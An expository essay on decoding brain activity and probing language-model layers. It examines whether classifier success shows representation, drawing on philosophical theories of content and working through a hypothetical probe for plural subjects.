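# What decoding and probing show about representation in brains and neural networks

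## How decoding and probing work, and what "representation" can mean

A classifier is a procedure, fitted to labelled examples, that assigns new cases to categories. In neuroscience, decoding means training a classifier to predict a stimulus, task condition or mental state from recorded brain activity. When the classifier uses many measurements jointly, researchers call the method multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA). Researchers who study artificial neural networks use similar classifiers, called probes, to predict a property of the input from the network's activations, the vectors of numbers that its layers produce. In both fields, when a classifier succeeds, researchers tend to conclude that the brain area or layer *represents* what the classifier predicted. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference in neuroscience the decoder's dictum and argue that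 it is false. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "represents" means, since the word can express a weak claim or a strong one.

### A decoding study

Suppose a person in a scanner looks at a grating, a pattern of parallel stripes that tilt either left or right. The experimenter wants to know whether activity in the primary visual cortex (V1), where visual signals first reach the cortex, differs between the two tilts. Ritchie and colleagues use a case like this to divide a decoding study into three steps: measuring patterns of activity, selecting some of the measurements, and classifying them.

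Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the oxygen level of the blood, which changes with the activity of nearby neurons. It measures this in small blocks of tissue called voxels, typically two or three millimetres across. Each presentation of a grating yields one number per voxel. The experimenter keeps only the voxels in the region of interest, here V1. If 50 voxels remain, each presentation gives a list of 50 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 50-dimensional space.

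A linear classifier multiplies each voxel's response *x* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅₀*x*₅₀ + *b*

The output is "right" if *s* is above zero and "left" otherwise. The weights and the constant *b* define a flat boundary in the 50-dimensional space, and training finds the boundary that best separates the labelled presentations. With many voxels and few presentations, some boundary will fit almost any data, even noise, so the experimenter trains the classifier on one part of the data and tests it on the rest. Usually the experimenter repeats this with each part as the test set and averages the accuracies.

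A classifier that guesses between two gratings will be right 50 per cent of the time on average, but on a small test set it can score 54 per cent by luck. *Non‐stimulated regions in early visual cortex*, an fMRI study of visual perception, estimated the effect of luck by shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole procedure. The researchers drew one of these shuffled accuracies at random for each participant, took the mean across participants, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. This gave the range of mean accuracies to expect when there is nothing to find, and they counted a result as real only if it exceeded 95 per cent of those means.

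Haynes and Rees (2005), in *Predicting the orientation of invisible stimuli*, carried out almost exactly the study just described. Four people viewed gratings tilted 45 degrees to the left or right. The researchers trained a linear classifier for each person on seven of eight scanning sessions and tested it on the eighth. The classifier was right about 60 per cent of the time when it used only the voxel that differed most between the gratings, and about 80 per cent of the time when it used a single two-second measurement of 20 to 50 voxels. Averaging the activity of all the V1 voxels, as older methods of analysis did, showed no difference between the gratings.

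The result surprised people because a V1 voxel covers so many neurons that it might be expected to respond equally to every orientation. Cells in V1 respond most strongly to particular orientations, and cells with similar preferences lie together in clusters far narrower than a voxel. A typical V1 voxel holds about 40,000 neurons, according to *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*. Many voxels still respond slightly more to one orientation than to another, and a weighted sum accumulates these slight biases. *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain* (Kamitani and Tong, 2005) used the same idea to tell apart eight orientations. The signal the classifier used was stable in two of the participants. When it was trained on one day and tested more than a month later, its errors grew only from 17.9 to 18.9 degrees in one person and from 21.0 to 21.7 in the other.

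### A probing study

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether layer 12 of a language model distinguishes parts of speech. The model turns each word into a vector and transforms that vector layer by layer before it predicts the next word. (Strictly, it works on tokens, which may be pieces of words.) The researcher runs thousands of sentences through the model and records the vector *h* that layer 12 produces for each word. Selection here means choosing a layer and a position, whereas the neuroscientist chose a brain region. Each word also needs a label, such as noun, verb or adjective.

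Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, give the standard form of a linear probe:

*ŷ* = *g*(*Wh* + *b*)

The matrix *W* has one row of weights for each part of speech, so *Wh* + *b* is a list of scores, each a weighted sum like the one for the voxels. The function *g* turns the scores into probabilities, and *ŷ* is the prediction. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce errors on the labelled examples and leaves the language model unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on sentences it was not trained on.

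Comparing a probe's accuracy with chance is less straightforward for parts of speech than for gratings. Nouns are common, so a probe that always outputs "noun" will beat one that guesses evenly among the categories. Most words also have a usual part of speech, so a probe that has only learned to recognise individual words will do well. Researchers have devised baselines to account for this, such as the same probe trained on random labels.

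If the probe beats a suitable baseline, part of speech is *decodable* from layer 12, meaning that a classifier of a stated kind can predict it better than chance. The kind of classifier matters because a linear probe may fail where a probe with hidden layers succeeds. Low accuracy can therefore mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it, as Barez and colleagues note. Even when accuracy is high, the rest of the model may ignore the information, which may be left over from earlier processing. Neither the scanner study nor the probe study measures what the brain or the network does next.

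### Vehicle, content and downstream system

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room warms. When the strip bends far enough, it opens a switch that turns off the boiler. The strip's curvature is the *vehicle*, the physical state that represents something. The *content* is what that state represents, roughly that the room has reached a certain temperature. The switch and the boiler make up the *downstream system*, the parts that receive the state and act on it, which philosophers also call the consumer. If someone puts a lamp next to the strip, its heat will bend the strip and turn off the boiler even when the room is cold. This is *misrepresentation*, because the strip's state represents the room as warmer than it is.

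The curvature of a bimetallic strip correlates with the temperature, but also with other things, such as the time of day and the month. An engineer with a year of readings could train a classifier to predict the month from the curvature with better-than-chance accuracy, but few people would conclude that the strip represents the month. Theories of content disagree about what makes one of these correlates the content and not the others. But most theorists would accept something like the lightweight notion that Ritchie and colleagues adopt, on which a representation is an internal state that carries informational content *and* plays a role in the system because of the information it carries.

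In the scanner study, the candidate vehicle is the pattern of firing among neurons in V1. The voxel pattern is only an indirect trace of that firing, since no later brain area takes V1's blood oxygen level as input. In the language model, the candidate vehicle is the activation vector, and the probe receives the same vector that layer 13 receives. In both cases, the label supplies the candidate content, and the experimenter adds the classifier to play the role of a downstream system.

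### Four aspects and three levels

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate four aspects of what researchers mean by "representation": a state may carry information, the information may be useful, it may be in a usable format, and the system may use it. Different fields stress these aspects to different degrees, and the group, made up of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, does not try to agree on a definition.

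Their example is a rat looking for food in a maze. A state in its brain carries information about the texture of the walls if it depends statistically on that texture. This information doesn't help the rat find its way through the maze, but it would help if the rat considered climbing out, so usefulness always depends on the task. Information can also be useful without being in a convenient format. The signals that leave the retina contain information about which object is in view, which is useful for almost everything an animal does, but a simple readout can recover it only after several further stages of processing. A state could also hold useful information in a convenient format without affecting what the rat does.

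Baker and colleagues then sort uses of the word "representation" into three levels. At Level 1, *representations as information*, any internal state that carries information about something represents it. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. This permissiveness is useful to computer scientists, who can call the activity of a hidden layer a representation of the input and study its mathematical properties without first settling whether it "really" is one. But Level 1 has no account of error. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image may reach to the left for an object on the right. Her visual system carries as much information about the object's location as anyone's, so the amount of information gives no reason to call its state wrong. Level 1 also does not assign a state one specific content. A V1 cell that responds to an edge in the image also carries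 information about the boundary between two objects and about a bit of surface texture, so at Level 1 it represents all of them.

At Level 2, *representations as usable*, the term covers only states that could contribute to the system's success, because their information is relevant to its goals, is in a format that a later stage could use, or both. Linear decoding is the standard example. The experimenter picks a property that presumably matters to the animal and a classifier simple enough to stand in for the next stage of processing. Representational similarity analysis, which compares systems by the distances between their responses, also belongs here. Researchers at this level can explain how a system might do what it does. They can also explain why brains and networks have so many stages, since processing can make information about the stimulus easier to extract even though it cannot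 add any. They can also identify errors. If one assumes that a certain area's task is to detect faces, then its response to an electrical outlet is a mistake. But the researcher supplies the assumptions about the task and the decoder, and Level 2 includes no way to settle disputes about them.

At Level 3, *representations as used*, the state must causally affect later processing or behaviour. Many parts of a monkey's nervous system carry information about the direction in which a cloud of dots is drifting. The claim that one area, MT, represents the direction rests largely on experiments in which intervening on MT changed the monkey's decisions. Yet evidence that a state is used can leave its content open. Neuroscientists have known for decades that the optic tectum, a structure in the frog's brain, responds to small dark moving spots and mediates the frog's strike at prey, but they still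 debate whether its activity means "frog food" or "small moving object". Level 3 also excludes states that will matter only later, such as a foreign phrase that someone has memorised by sound and does not yet understand.

Baker and colleagues insist that each level suits its own research projects, and that the higher levels are not better than the lower ones and do not simply contain them. That seems right. An engineer who wants to reuse a network's features for a new task, for example, doesn't need to know whether the original network used them. But the three levels need different evidence, and researchers go wrong when they gather evidence at one level and draw a conclusion at another.

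The sentence "layer 12 represents part of speech" can mean three different things. At Level 1 it means that the activations in layer 12 depend statistically on part of speech. This is close to trivial, since it is true of any layer that still distinguishes one word from another, and even of the printed text. At Level 2 it means that a simple readout, usually a weighted sum, can recover part of speech from layer 12, and perhaps also that part of speech is relevant to predicting the next word. A good linear probe is direct evidence for the claim about the readout. A failed probe is evidence only that the information is not there in a form the probe can read, because it may be there in another form. At Level 3 the sentence means that later layers use the information the probe found. If they do, changing only the part-of-speech information for the word "record" from noun to verb should make the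 model continue as though the word were a verb. Probe accuracy does not test that prediction. Two researchers could therefore agree on every measurement of the network, including an excellent probe result, and still disagree about whether layer 12 represents part of speech.

In a second experiment, Haynes and Rees flashed each grating for 17 milliseconds between masking patterns, so that participants could not see which way it tilted. Participants' guesses were right 50.3 per cent of the time, while a classifier that used 100 voxels from V1 was right about 57 per cent of the time. Haynes and Rees concluded that V1 can represent information about orientation that people cannot use for a simple discrimination. That conclusion is acceptable at Level 1 or Level 2. At Level 3, if the relevant behaviour is the participant's answer, V1 did not represent the orientation of the hidden gratings. But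 earlier experiments had found that gratings too fine to see can still produce aftereffects that depend on their orientation, which suggests that unseen orientation influences some later process.

A claim about use therefore requires a user. Baker and colleagues define the user broadly, as any process or entity that receives the state as input and performs the task in question. It may be the whole animal, a later brain area or network layer, or a scientist outside the system. The classifier in the scanner study is an outside user, so its success shows what an outsider can do with activity in V1. With the hidden gratings, it did the task better than the person whose brain was scanned.

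### How researchers use the word

Researchers mean different things by "representation". For *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* (2017), Vilarroya wrote in 2016 to 266 researchers who had recently published papers and asked for their intuitive definition of the term. Half worked with multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA) and half on place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular location. He received 102 usable replies and, by his account, about as many definitions. All but one of the respondents mentioned both a neural component and something in the environment, and most could probably accept that the neural activity "stands for" the environmental feature. They disagreed about what "standing for" means. Some described it as pointing to a thing, others as carrying information about it, encoding it, or mirroring it as a map does.

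*Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery, 2023) reports a survey that tested how researchers use the word "represents" instead of asking them to define it. Of the 736 people who completed the survey, the analysis included 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers, most of them in the United States. Participants read short descriptions of experiments in which a neuron or brain area responded to pictures, such as faces, and rated their agreement with six ways of describing the response on a seven-point scale. A very large majority in all three groups held that cognition involves representations. The neuroscientists and psychologists readily agreed that a particular brain response "responds to", "processes" or "carries information about" the stimulus, but on average they neither agreed nor disagreed that it "represents"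 the stimulus. Their answers about "represents" clustered around the middle of the scale rather than splitting into two opposed groups.

It made little difference whether the description concerned one neuron or a whole area. People also did not become more willing to say "represents" when they learned that the area belonged to a larger network for recognising faces. In the last scenario, a face-responsive area responded once to a house, and neuroscientists and psychologists tended to reject the suggestion that it had misrepresented the house. Machery explained why this matters in a discussion that Middlebrooks recorded with several of the disputants (*What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, 2025). Smoke is a sign of fire but cannot misrepresent it, whereas a map can misrepresent a city. If neuroscientists will not speak of error, what they call "representations"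 may be more like smoke than like maps.

Favela and Machery conclude from the results that the concept is unclear and should be reformed or eliminated. In a commentary, Richmond (2023) objects that the survey tests only whether scientists can sort brain activity into representations and everything else, and that a concept may be useful in other ways. Engineers model traffic as a fluid without believing that it is one, and a questionnaire about whether various traffic jams are fluids would not test whether the model is useful. The objection is a reason not to eliminate the concept, but it doesn't dispute the survey's finding. The neutral answers may also have been prudent, since the scenarios mostly reported correlations, and a researcher who thinks at Level 3 should withhold judgement on a correlation. That explanation would be more convincing if the information about the larger network had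 changed the answers, though that scenario didn't describe an intervention either.

A much smaller poll suggests a gap between what researchers have in mind and what they can show. At a 2024 computational neuroscience conference, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster to mark the level at which they think about representation and the level at which they publish. Some thought at a higher level than they published, and nobody reported the reverse. The poll was informal and the sample small, but the result fits their observation that when a study shows only that neurons correlate with a stimulus, readers often take the word "represent" to imply that later brain areas use the correlation.

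A classifier's accuracy is one kind of evidence about a brain or a network. Researchers also compare the similarity structure of responses, relate decoded information to behaviour, intervene on internal states, and study errors. Different kinds of evidence may support different claims about a state: that it carries information, that a later stage could use that information, that a later stage does use it, or that the state has a particular content, which can be inaccurate.

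## What theories of representation require of the evidence

A theory of content aims to explain what makes a vehicle represent one thing and not another. Philosophers developed most of these theories for beliefs and perceptions, but each implies something about what an experimenter would have to find out before assigning a content to a state. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend that researchers who study the internal workings of networks use these theories to refine their experiments.

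An invented case makes the differences between the theories easier to see. A language model is given the start of a sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and is about to predict the next word. Researchers record the activation vector of a middle layer at this point and train a linear probe to predict from it whether the subject is plural. On new sentences, half of them with plural subjects, the probe is right 95 per cent of the time. Most of its mistakes are on sentences like "The key to the cabinets", where a noun that differs in number from the subject comes between it and the verb. We can say the layer is in its *plural state* whenever the probe outputs "plural". Does the plural state represent that the subject is plural?

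### Correlation and the disjunction problem

The probe result does establish a correlation. On the definition that Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives, an item *a* in state *F* carries correlational information about whether *b* is in state *G* if

*P*(*Gb* | *Fa*) ≠ *P*(*Gb*)

If the probe errs equally often in both directions, the probability that the subject is plural rises from 0.5 to 0.95 once we know the layer is in its plural state. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) uses mutual information for the same purpose. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Knowing the probe's output reduces uncertainty about the subject's number from 1 bit to about 0.29 bits, so the output carries about 0.71 bits of information about number.

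A simple causal theory holds that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that such a theory cannot account for error. Suppose a state in someone's brain occurs when she sees a dog and, occasionally, when she sees a horse in poor light. On the simple theory, the state means "dog or poorly lit horse", because both reliably cause it. It is therefore correct in both cases, even though it is natural to say that the state means "dog" and that she mistook the horse for one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the best-known formulation of this "disjunction problem" to a 1984 paper by Fodor.

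The plural state occurs with plural subjects and with some singular subjects that have a plural noun after them. If we describe it as representing that the subject is plural, 5 per cent of its occurrences are errors. But we could also describe it as representing that the subject is plural *or* that the sentence is one of those misleading singular ones, and then it is never wrong. The probe's accuracy is the same on both descriptions. The researchers counted disagreements with their own choice of labels as mistakes. Labelling each sentence by the noun nearest the verb would have given a different figure, perhaps a higher one.

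A more accurate probe would not help much to establish what a state represents, because the content need not be the state's strongest correlate. Shea points out that a disjunction is always more likely than either of its parts. For example, a bird overhead is more likely to be an eagle or a crow than to be an eagle. A rule that picked the strongest correlate as the content would therefore tend to select long disjunctions. It would also tend to select the state's immediate neighbours, since brain activity usually correlates best with other brain activity. Some weak correlations also matter a great deal, since an animal may do well to flee when it hears a sound that only slightly raises the chance of a predator.

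Fodor's own solution, published in 1987, was *asymmetric dependence*. Horses cause the "dog" state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing it, horses would stop too, but if horses stopped, dogs would still cause it. Applying this to the language model requires finding out how each noun's number reaches the layer. Perhaps a single mechanism picks out the subject and copies its number, but sometimes picks the wrong noun. Disabling the mechanism would then eliminate both the correct responses and the false alarms, while preventing it from picking the wrong noun would eliminate only the false alarms. Researchers could test both predictions by intervening on earlier layers, which the probe study did not do.

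However, the network may have two mechanisms, one that copies the number of the subject and one that copies the number of the nearest noun. Disabling the first would then leave the false alarms in place, so the asymmetry that Fodor requires would be missing, although most people would still want to call them false alarms. Fodor could reply that his condition is only sufficient for content, so a case that fails it is not a counterexample. But then the researcher can't use the theory to decide what the two-mechanism network represents.

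### Dretske and the function of indicating

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske argues that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Adding function to correlation allows for error, because a state can fail to perform its function. The strip in the thermostat has the function of indicating the temperature, not the month, because the engineer put it there for its correlation with temperature. An identical strip in a drawer would correlate with temperature equally well but represent nothing, because it would not have the function of indicating anything.

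On Dretske's account, learning from reward plays the role in wiring an animal's brain that an engineer plays in wiring a device. In an example Shea uses to explain the account, a light comes on when there is a peanut on the right. The animal reaches right in response to the light, gets the peanut, and becomes more likely to reach right the next time. The internal state that responds to the light comes to control the reach because it correlates with the peanut's location. Since that correlation explains the wiring, the state represents the peanut's location.

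The probe shows that the language model's plural state correlates with the subject's number, but not that this correlation is why later layers came to depend on the state. Evidence for that comes from the training history, which is easier to get for a network than for a brain. Researchers can save copies of the network at intervals during training and measure, in each copy, how well the layer tracks subject number and how much its state affects the choice of verb. They can also train a second network on text without any sentences in which the subject and the nearest noun differ in number. If the second network matches the verb to the nearest noun and the original does not, the removed sentences are what led the original to match the verb to the subject.

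Shea raises a difficulty for Dretske's account, which applies most naturally when a state already correlates with something and learning then connects it to behaviour. When a network learns, the correlation and the connection can develop together, so there may be no point in training at which the plural state tracked subject number but did not yet affect anything. Shea therefore drops the requirement that the correlation come first, but still requires that it help explain why training kept the connection.

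Tyler Burge argued more broadly that accounts of this kind make representation trivial. De Sá Pereira agrees that Dretske's theory, by extending to bacteria and protozoa, weakens a concept that psychology uses for much more complex creatures. Dretske's partial reply was that natural selection can give a state the function of indicating something, but only learning can make what the state indicates explain the organism's present behaviour. A bacterium therefore has representations of a sort but no reasons for what it does. This would not satisfy Burge, but it would distinguish a bacterium from a network that learned to use its plural state, because what that state indicates would help explain what the network does.

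### Millikan and the needs of the downstream system

Ruth Millikan holds that a state's content is the condition that must hold for the system receiving it to respond successfully, in the way that explains why such responses evolved. Her best-known example is the honeybee. A bee returning from a source of nectar performs a dance, and the direction and distance other bees then fly depend on it. Two seconds of vertical waggling might send them 400 metres towards the sun. In the past, such flights helped bees survive and reproduce when there was nectar 400 metres away in that direction, so the dance represents nectar at that location. David Papineau defends a similar theory and applies it in *Teleosemantics* to the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys run into trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third. On his account, the calls represent a leopard, an eagle and a snake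 respectively, because those are the circumstances in which each response would help the monkeys survive.

Accuracy therefore matters much less than it does in a decoding study. Shea's example is sperm, which have the function of fertilising an egg although very few ever do. Similarly, an alarm call could be false nine times out of ten and still represent an eagle, if the tenth occasion explains why monkeys respond to it. On Millikan's view, then, 95 per cent accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for representation.

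The probe study gives no information about the later layers. Suppose they respond to the plural state by raising the probability of "are" and lowering that of "is". Training would have strengthened this response when the next word was a plural verb. Usually the verb was plural because the subject was plural, so "the subject is plural" is a good candidate for the state's content. "A plural verb comes next" is also a candidate, and it can be true when the subject is singular, because people sometimes write "The key to the cabinets are". If the training text contains enough slips of this kind, the plural state may help the network predict them. Some of the states scored as errors in the probe study would then have helped the later layers predict the next word correctly.

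To decide between the two candidates, researchers would first have to trace how the plural state affects the predicted verb. They could then look at how often human writers make agreement slips after different kinds of misleading phrase. If the plural state appears after singular subjects mainly where writers tend to make these slips, that favours the content about the coming verb. If it appears where the grammar is hard to parse but writers rarely slip, that favours the content about the subject and suggests that the false alarms are real mistakes.

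Shea's main objection is that brains do not seem to contain the kind of downstream systems the theory needs. Neural circuits run forwards, backwards and sideways, and behaviour depends on many states at once. One can treat each stage as the recipient of the stage before, but its output is then another representation, and it is unclear how to define success for that output without already knowing what it represents. A language model is simpler in one respect, because its processing ends in a predicted word, which is scored against the actual text during training. Success for the final output can therefore be defined without interpreting another internal state, though many components may contribute to that output.

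*Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (Mendelovici, 2012) raises a different objection to the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan. If nothing in the world were coloured, colour experience would be wrong in the same way every time, and theories that tie content to what a state tracks have difficulty allowing this. Millikan's theory allows a state that is nearly always wrong, but not one that has never been right. This restriction seems acceptable for the plural state, since it would be hard to explain why training kept a state that had never matched anything relevant to the next word.

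### Swampman

If a state's function determines its content, and its history determines its function, then two physically identical systems can differ in what they represent. In Donald Davidson's thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a living person. The duplicate, Swampman, walks and talks exactly as the original would. But he has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on an evolutionary theory like Millikan's, none of his states represents anything.

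A language model's weights are set at random before training, and by chance they could exactly match the weights that another network reached after months of training. A probe would read whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural from the untrained network with the same 95 per cent accuracy, and every intervention would have the same effect on both networks. If what a network represents depends on its history, the trained network may represent that the subject is plural while the untrained one does not, and no experiment on the networks as they now stand could reveal the difference.

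Many people take this as a reason to reject historical theories, because a scientist who explains behaviour by a representation seems to be describing how the system works now. Millikan replies that inductions about people succeed because humans form a kind with a shared history of descent and selection, and that Swampman does not belong to this kind. Shea finds this defence incomplete. The same predictions would come true of Swampman, which suggests that they depend on some present property he shares with humans.

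Shea's own answer is that representations explain why a system succeeds or fails, and at the moment of his creation Swampman has not succeeded or failed at anything. Shea imagines two swamp monkeys. One reaches accurately for any grape it sees, and the other reaches, just as dependably, 15 degrees to the right of it. At first nothing makes the first monkey's reach correct or the second monkey's reach a mistake. After a while, the first monkey has eaten grapes, which has helped to keep it alive and strengthened its habit of reaching. From then on its reaches can succeed or fail, and its internal states begin to acquire content. On this view some history is necessary, but it can be short and need not involve evolution.

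*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) concludes that the lack of an evolutionary past need not stop a language model from having representations, because learning can supply the functions. That seems right for a trained network. A network that has the same weights by luck is in a worse position than Swampman, who starts to learn at once. Unless someone trains it further, its weights never change, so getting something right doesn't make it more likely to do so again. Which part of a real model's training counts as the relevant history is a separate question.

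### Shea and task functions

Shea's full theory combines correlation with function, which matters for how experiments are designed. It starts from the *task function*, an outcome that a system produces robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. The outcome must also have been stabilised by natural selection or learning, have helped an organism to persist, or be what someone designed the system to produce. For example, reaching a bird feeder is a task function of a squirrel that gets there from many starting points, by many routes, and has learned to do so because it finds food there.

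A state represents a condition, on Shea's view, if its relation to that condition helps to explain how the system performs a task function. He illustrates this with a toy robot that moves along a line to a charging point and stops. One internal register, *r*, correlates with the robot's position, and another, *t*, correlates with the position of the charger. The robot computes

δ = *t* − *r*

and δ sets the speed of its wheels, which falls to zero when the robot arrives. Now suppose that a lamp stands at one end of the bench, so that the light gets dimmer along the line. The register *r* then correlates with brightness as well as with position. One could use the correlation with brightness to explain how the robot reaches the charger, but only by adding that brightness correlates with position. The correlation with position needs no such addition. Shea calls information that explains performance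 in this direct way *unmediated explanatory information*, and he holds that a state represents whatever it carries such information about.

Shea applies the same reasoning to ALCOVE, a small neural network that learns to sort objects into two categories. Each unit in its middle layer responds to a particular object. The unit's activity correlates most strongly with the pattern of activity at the input, then with the object's visual features, then with the object's identity, and least with its category. Shea concludes that the unit represents the object's identity, even though two other properties correlate more strongly with its activity. The input layer already deals with features and the output layer with categories, so a middle layer that registers individual objects best explains how the network gets from one to the other.

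A probe on a single layer is therefore only part of the evidence for the plural state. Researchers would also need to establish a task function, such as producing verbs that agree with their subjects, by showing that the network does this across many constructions and that training rewarded it. They would also need to know what the surrounding layers contribute, because the claim that this layer registers the subject's number is plausible only if earlier layers identify the subject and later layers adjust the verb.

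Shea also offers a fallible test that could separate "the subject is plural" from "the nearest noun is plural". The content is likely to be the condition for which a stronger correlation would most improve performance and a weaker one would most damage it. Suppose that in 92 of every 100 sentences the subject and the nearest noun have the same number, and the layer always registers that number correctly. In the other 8, suppose it matches the subject in 3 and the nearest noun in 5. The layer then matches the subject in 95 sentences and the nearest noun in 97, so a researcher who relied on decoding alone would choose the nearest noun. Suppose also that the verb follows whatever number the layer registers, so that agreement is correct in 95 sentences. If researchers intervened to make the layer always match the subject, agreement would be correct in all 100. If they made it always match the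 nearest noun, agreement would be correct in only 92. The test therefore favours the subject's number, even though the layer correlates with it less strongly.

Yetman objects that Shea ties representation too closely to success. Someone who consistently follows a map held the wrong way round will consistently get lost, but is still using a map. Yetman therefore requires only that a representation make robust behaviour possible, whether or not the behaviour succeeds. The example is less damaging to Shea than it looks, because a printed map gets its content from the people who made it, and Shea explicitly leaves such content outside his theory. Nobody gives an internal state its content in this way, so if the state had never contributed to success, it would be hard to say why it represented one thing and not another.

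Even with all this evidence, some indeterminacy would remain. Shea accepts that the state behind a frog's strike may be indeterminate between "fly" and "flying nutritious object", because nothing in the frog's life depends on the difference. He regards such indeterminacy as a fact about simple systems, which lack the means to draw the finer distinction. The plural state may be indeterminate in the same way between "the subject is plural" and "the subject takes a plural verb".

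### Structure that the system exploits

Structural theories of content hold that a set of vehicles can represent a set of things because relations among the vehicles correspond to relations among the things, as distances between marks on a map correspond to distances between towns. The rat's place cells are the standard biological example. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to activate one another, and Shea describes how a rat could use these links to work out the shortest route to food while standing still.

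Correspondence alone is far too easy to find. Shea notes that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already stood in some correspondence to the towns and rivers of India before the British surveyed the country. One can also define a relation among the vervets' three alarm calls that mirrors relative height, since eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards are higher than snakes. But the monkeys respond to each call separately, without comparing them, so the calls do not represent height. Shea therefore requires that the system's processing be sensitive to the relation among the vehicles, and that the corresponding relation in the world matter to the system's task. A correspondence that meets both conditions gives the vehicles content when it also helps to explain directly how the system performs the task.

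This answers the objection that structural theories make everything represent everything, but it also requires stronger evidence. Landau and Keren apply this requirement to the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the proposal that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow. The evidence for the hypothesis comes from measuring how similarly different networks arrange the same inputs. They argue that a matching arrangement does not show what either network represents or which of its states are errors.

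A structural theorist can learn very little from the 95 per cent result. It shows that the layer separates plural subjects from singular ones, but a single two-way distinction has almost no structure that could mirror anything. If later layers just respond to the plural state whenever it occurs, as the monkeys respond to a call, the relevant relation is correlation and a structural account adds nothing.

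A structural account is more useful for explaining how the network finds the subject. In "The keys to the cabinet", the word "keys" is the subject because of its grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence. The distances between the words' activation vectors might mirror such relations. To show that the network uses this correspondence, researchers would have to alter the distances while leaving each word's grammatical number decodable, then check whether the network begins to choose the wrong noun. If it still chose the right one, the correspondence would be real but unused, like the one between alarm calls and height.

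### Accounts that begin with explanation

The theories so far try to define "represents" as a relation in the world. In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond thinks this is the wrong place to begin. In his view, philosophers wanted to understand how explanations in neuroscience work, assumed that they work by attributing a special property to parts of the brain, and went looking for that property. He proposes asking instead what talk of representation enables scientists to do, and answers that it helps them project the structure of one domain onto another.

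Richmond's example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device of gears that calculated the movements of the sun and moon. Researchers describe a pin-and-slot component inside it as representing an irregularity in the moon's motion. This description lets them use what they know about astronomy as a model of how the gears affect one another, and it shows which part of the device should correspond to which part of the model. Richmond thinks the description can do this whether or not the gears represent the moon in a philosophically strict sense.

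Frances Egan's deflationary account is similar in spirit. She holds that the core of a computational theory specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, and that statements about what the mechanism's states represent in the environment are a gloss. The gloss connects the computation to the ability that researchers want to explain, and may change when their interests do. Rosa Cao puts more weight on a representation's downstream effects. In a passage that Yetman quotes, she writes that changing a representation should change later behaviour "in intelligible ways relating to the putative content".

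On accounts like these, saying that a network represents "the subject is plural" is justified if a grammatical description of the network helps people understand and predict it. The probe has shown that one part of such a description fits one layer. Researchers could test the description against a rival that mentions only surface cues, such as the ending of the nearest noun. They would use each description to predict which verb the network chooses in unfamiliar constructions, and what happens when someone switches the layer from its singular to its plural state. The grammatical description would be the better one if the switch produced plural verbs throughout the sentence, including in a later clause with the same subject, without otherwise changing the network's predictions. If the switch produced plural verbs in some constructions and gibberish in others, "plural" would explain less than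 the probe's accuracy suggested.

One worry is that this makes content depend on the interests of whoever is explaining the behaviour. Shea resists the view that a state represents whatever would best explain the behaviour, because several different contents may explain it about equally well. He instead ties content to the causal explanation of how the system came to perform its task. Richmond replies to the worry by calling his position realist. A model may borrow its structure from grammar or astronomy, but the causes it describes exist in the network or the gears, and the model can be wrong about them. He can therefore say that a claim about the plural state is false when the layer does not affect the verb. He has more difficulty saying that the plural state itself misrepresented "The key to the cabinets", because on his account the researchers' model sets the standard of error.

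## Decoding brain activity: why success does not show representation

Fodor, Dretske, Millikan and Shea all hold that a representation must do more than correlate with what it represents. A neuroscientist could agree and still treat successful decoding as evidence, though not proof, of representation, just as fever is evidence of infection. Ritchie and colleagues argue that even this weaker claim is false. The claim is known as the decoder's dictum, and they state it as the view that success in decoding information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence about what that pattern represents.

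### The argument for the dictum

Researchers seldom explain why the dictum should be true, so Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct a four-premise argument for it from remarks in the literature.

Successful decoding reveals information that is latent in the activity. If a classifier can tell apart the patterns from two conditions in data it was not trained on, the patterns must differ systematically between the conditions. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, add that testing on new data makes the method conservative. A wrong assumption about the noise will lower the classifier's accuracy, so it is more likely to hide information than to lead to a false detection.

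The second premise concerns population codes, in which many neurons jointly represent something although each responds to a range of inputs. If V1 represents orientation in such a code, some procedure must be able to recover orientation from the activity, or later areas could not use that information. This premise implies only that whatever such a code represents can be decoded. The dictum needs more support because it infers representation from decodability.

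The third premise is an informational view of content, close to Dretske's. On this view, a state represents what it carries information about, as long as the format of the information lets the state function as its carrier. This condition excludes cases like the retina's information about objects, which is not yet in a convenient format. Neuroscientists call information "explicit" when a later stage could read it out directly.

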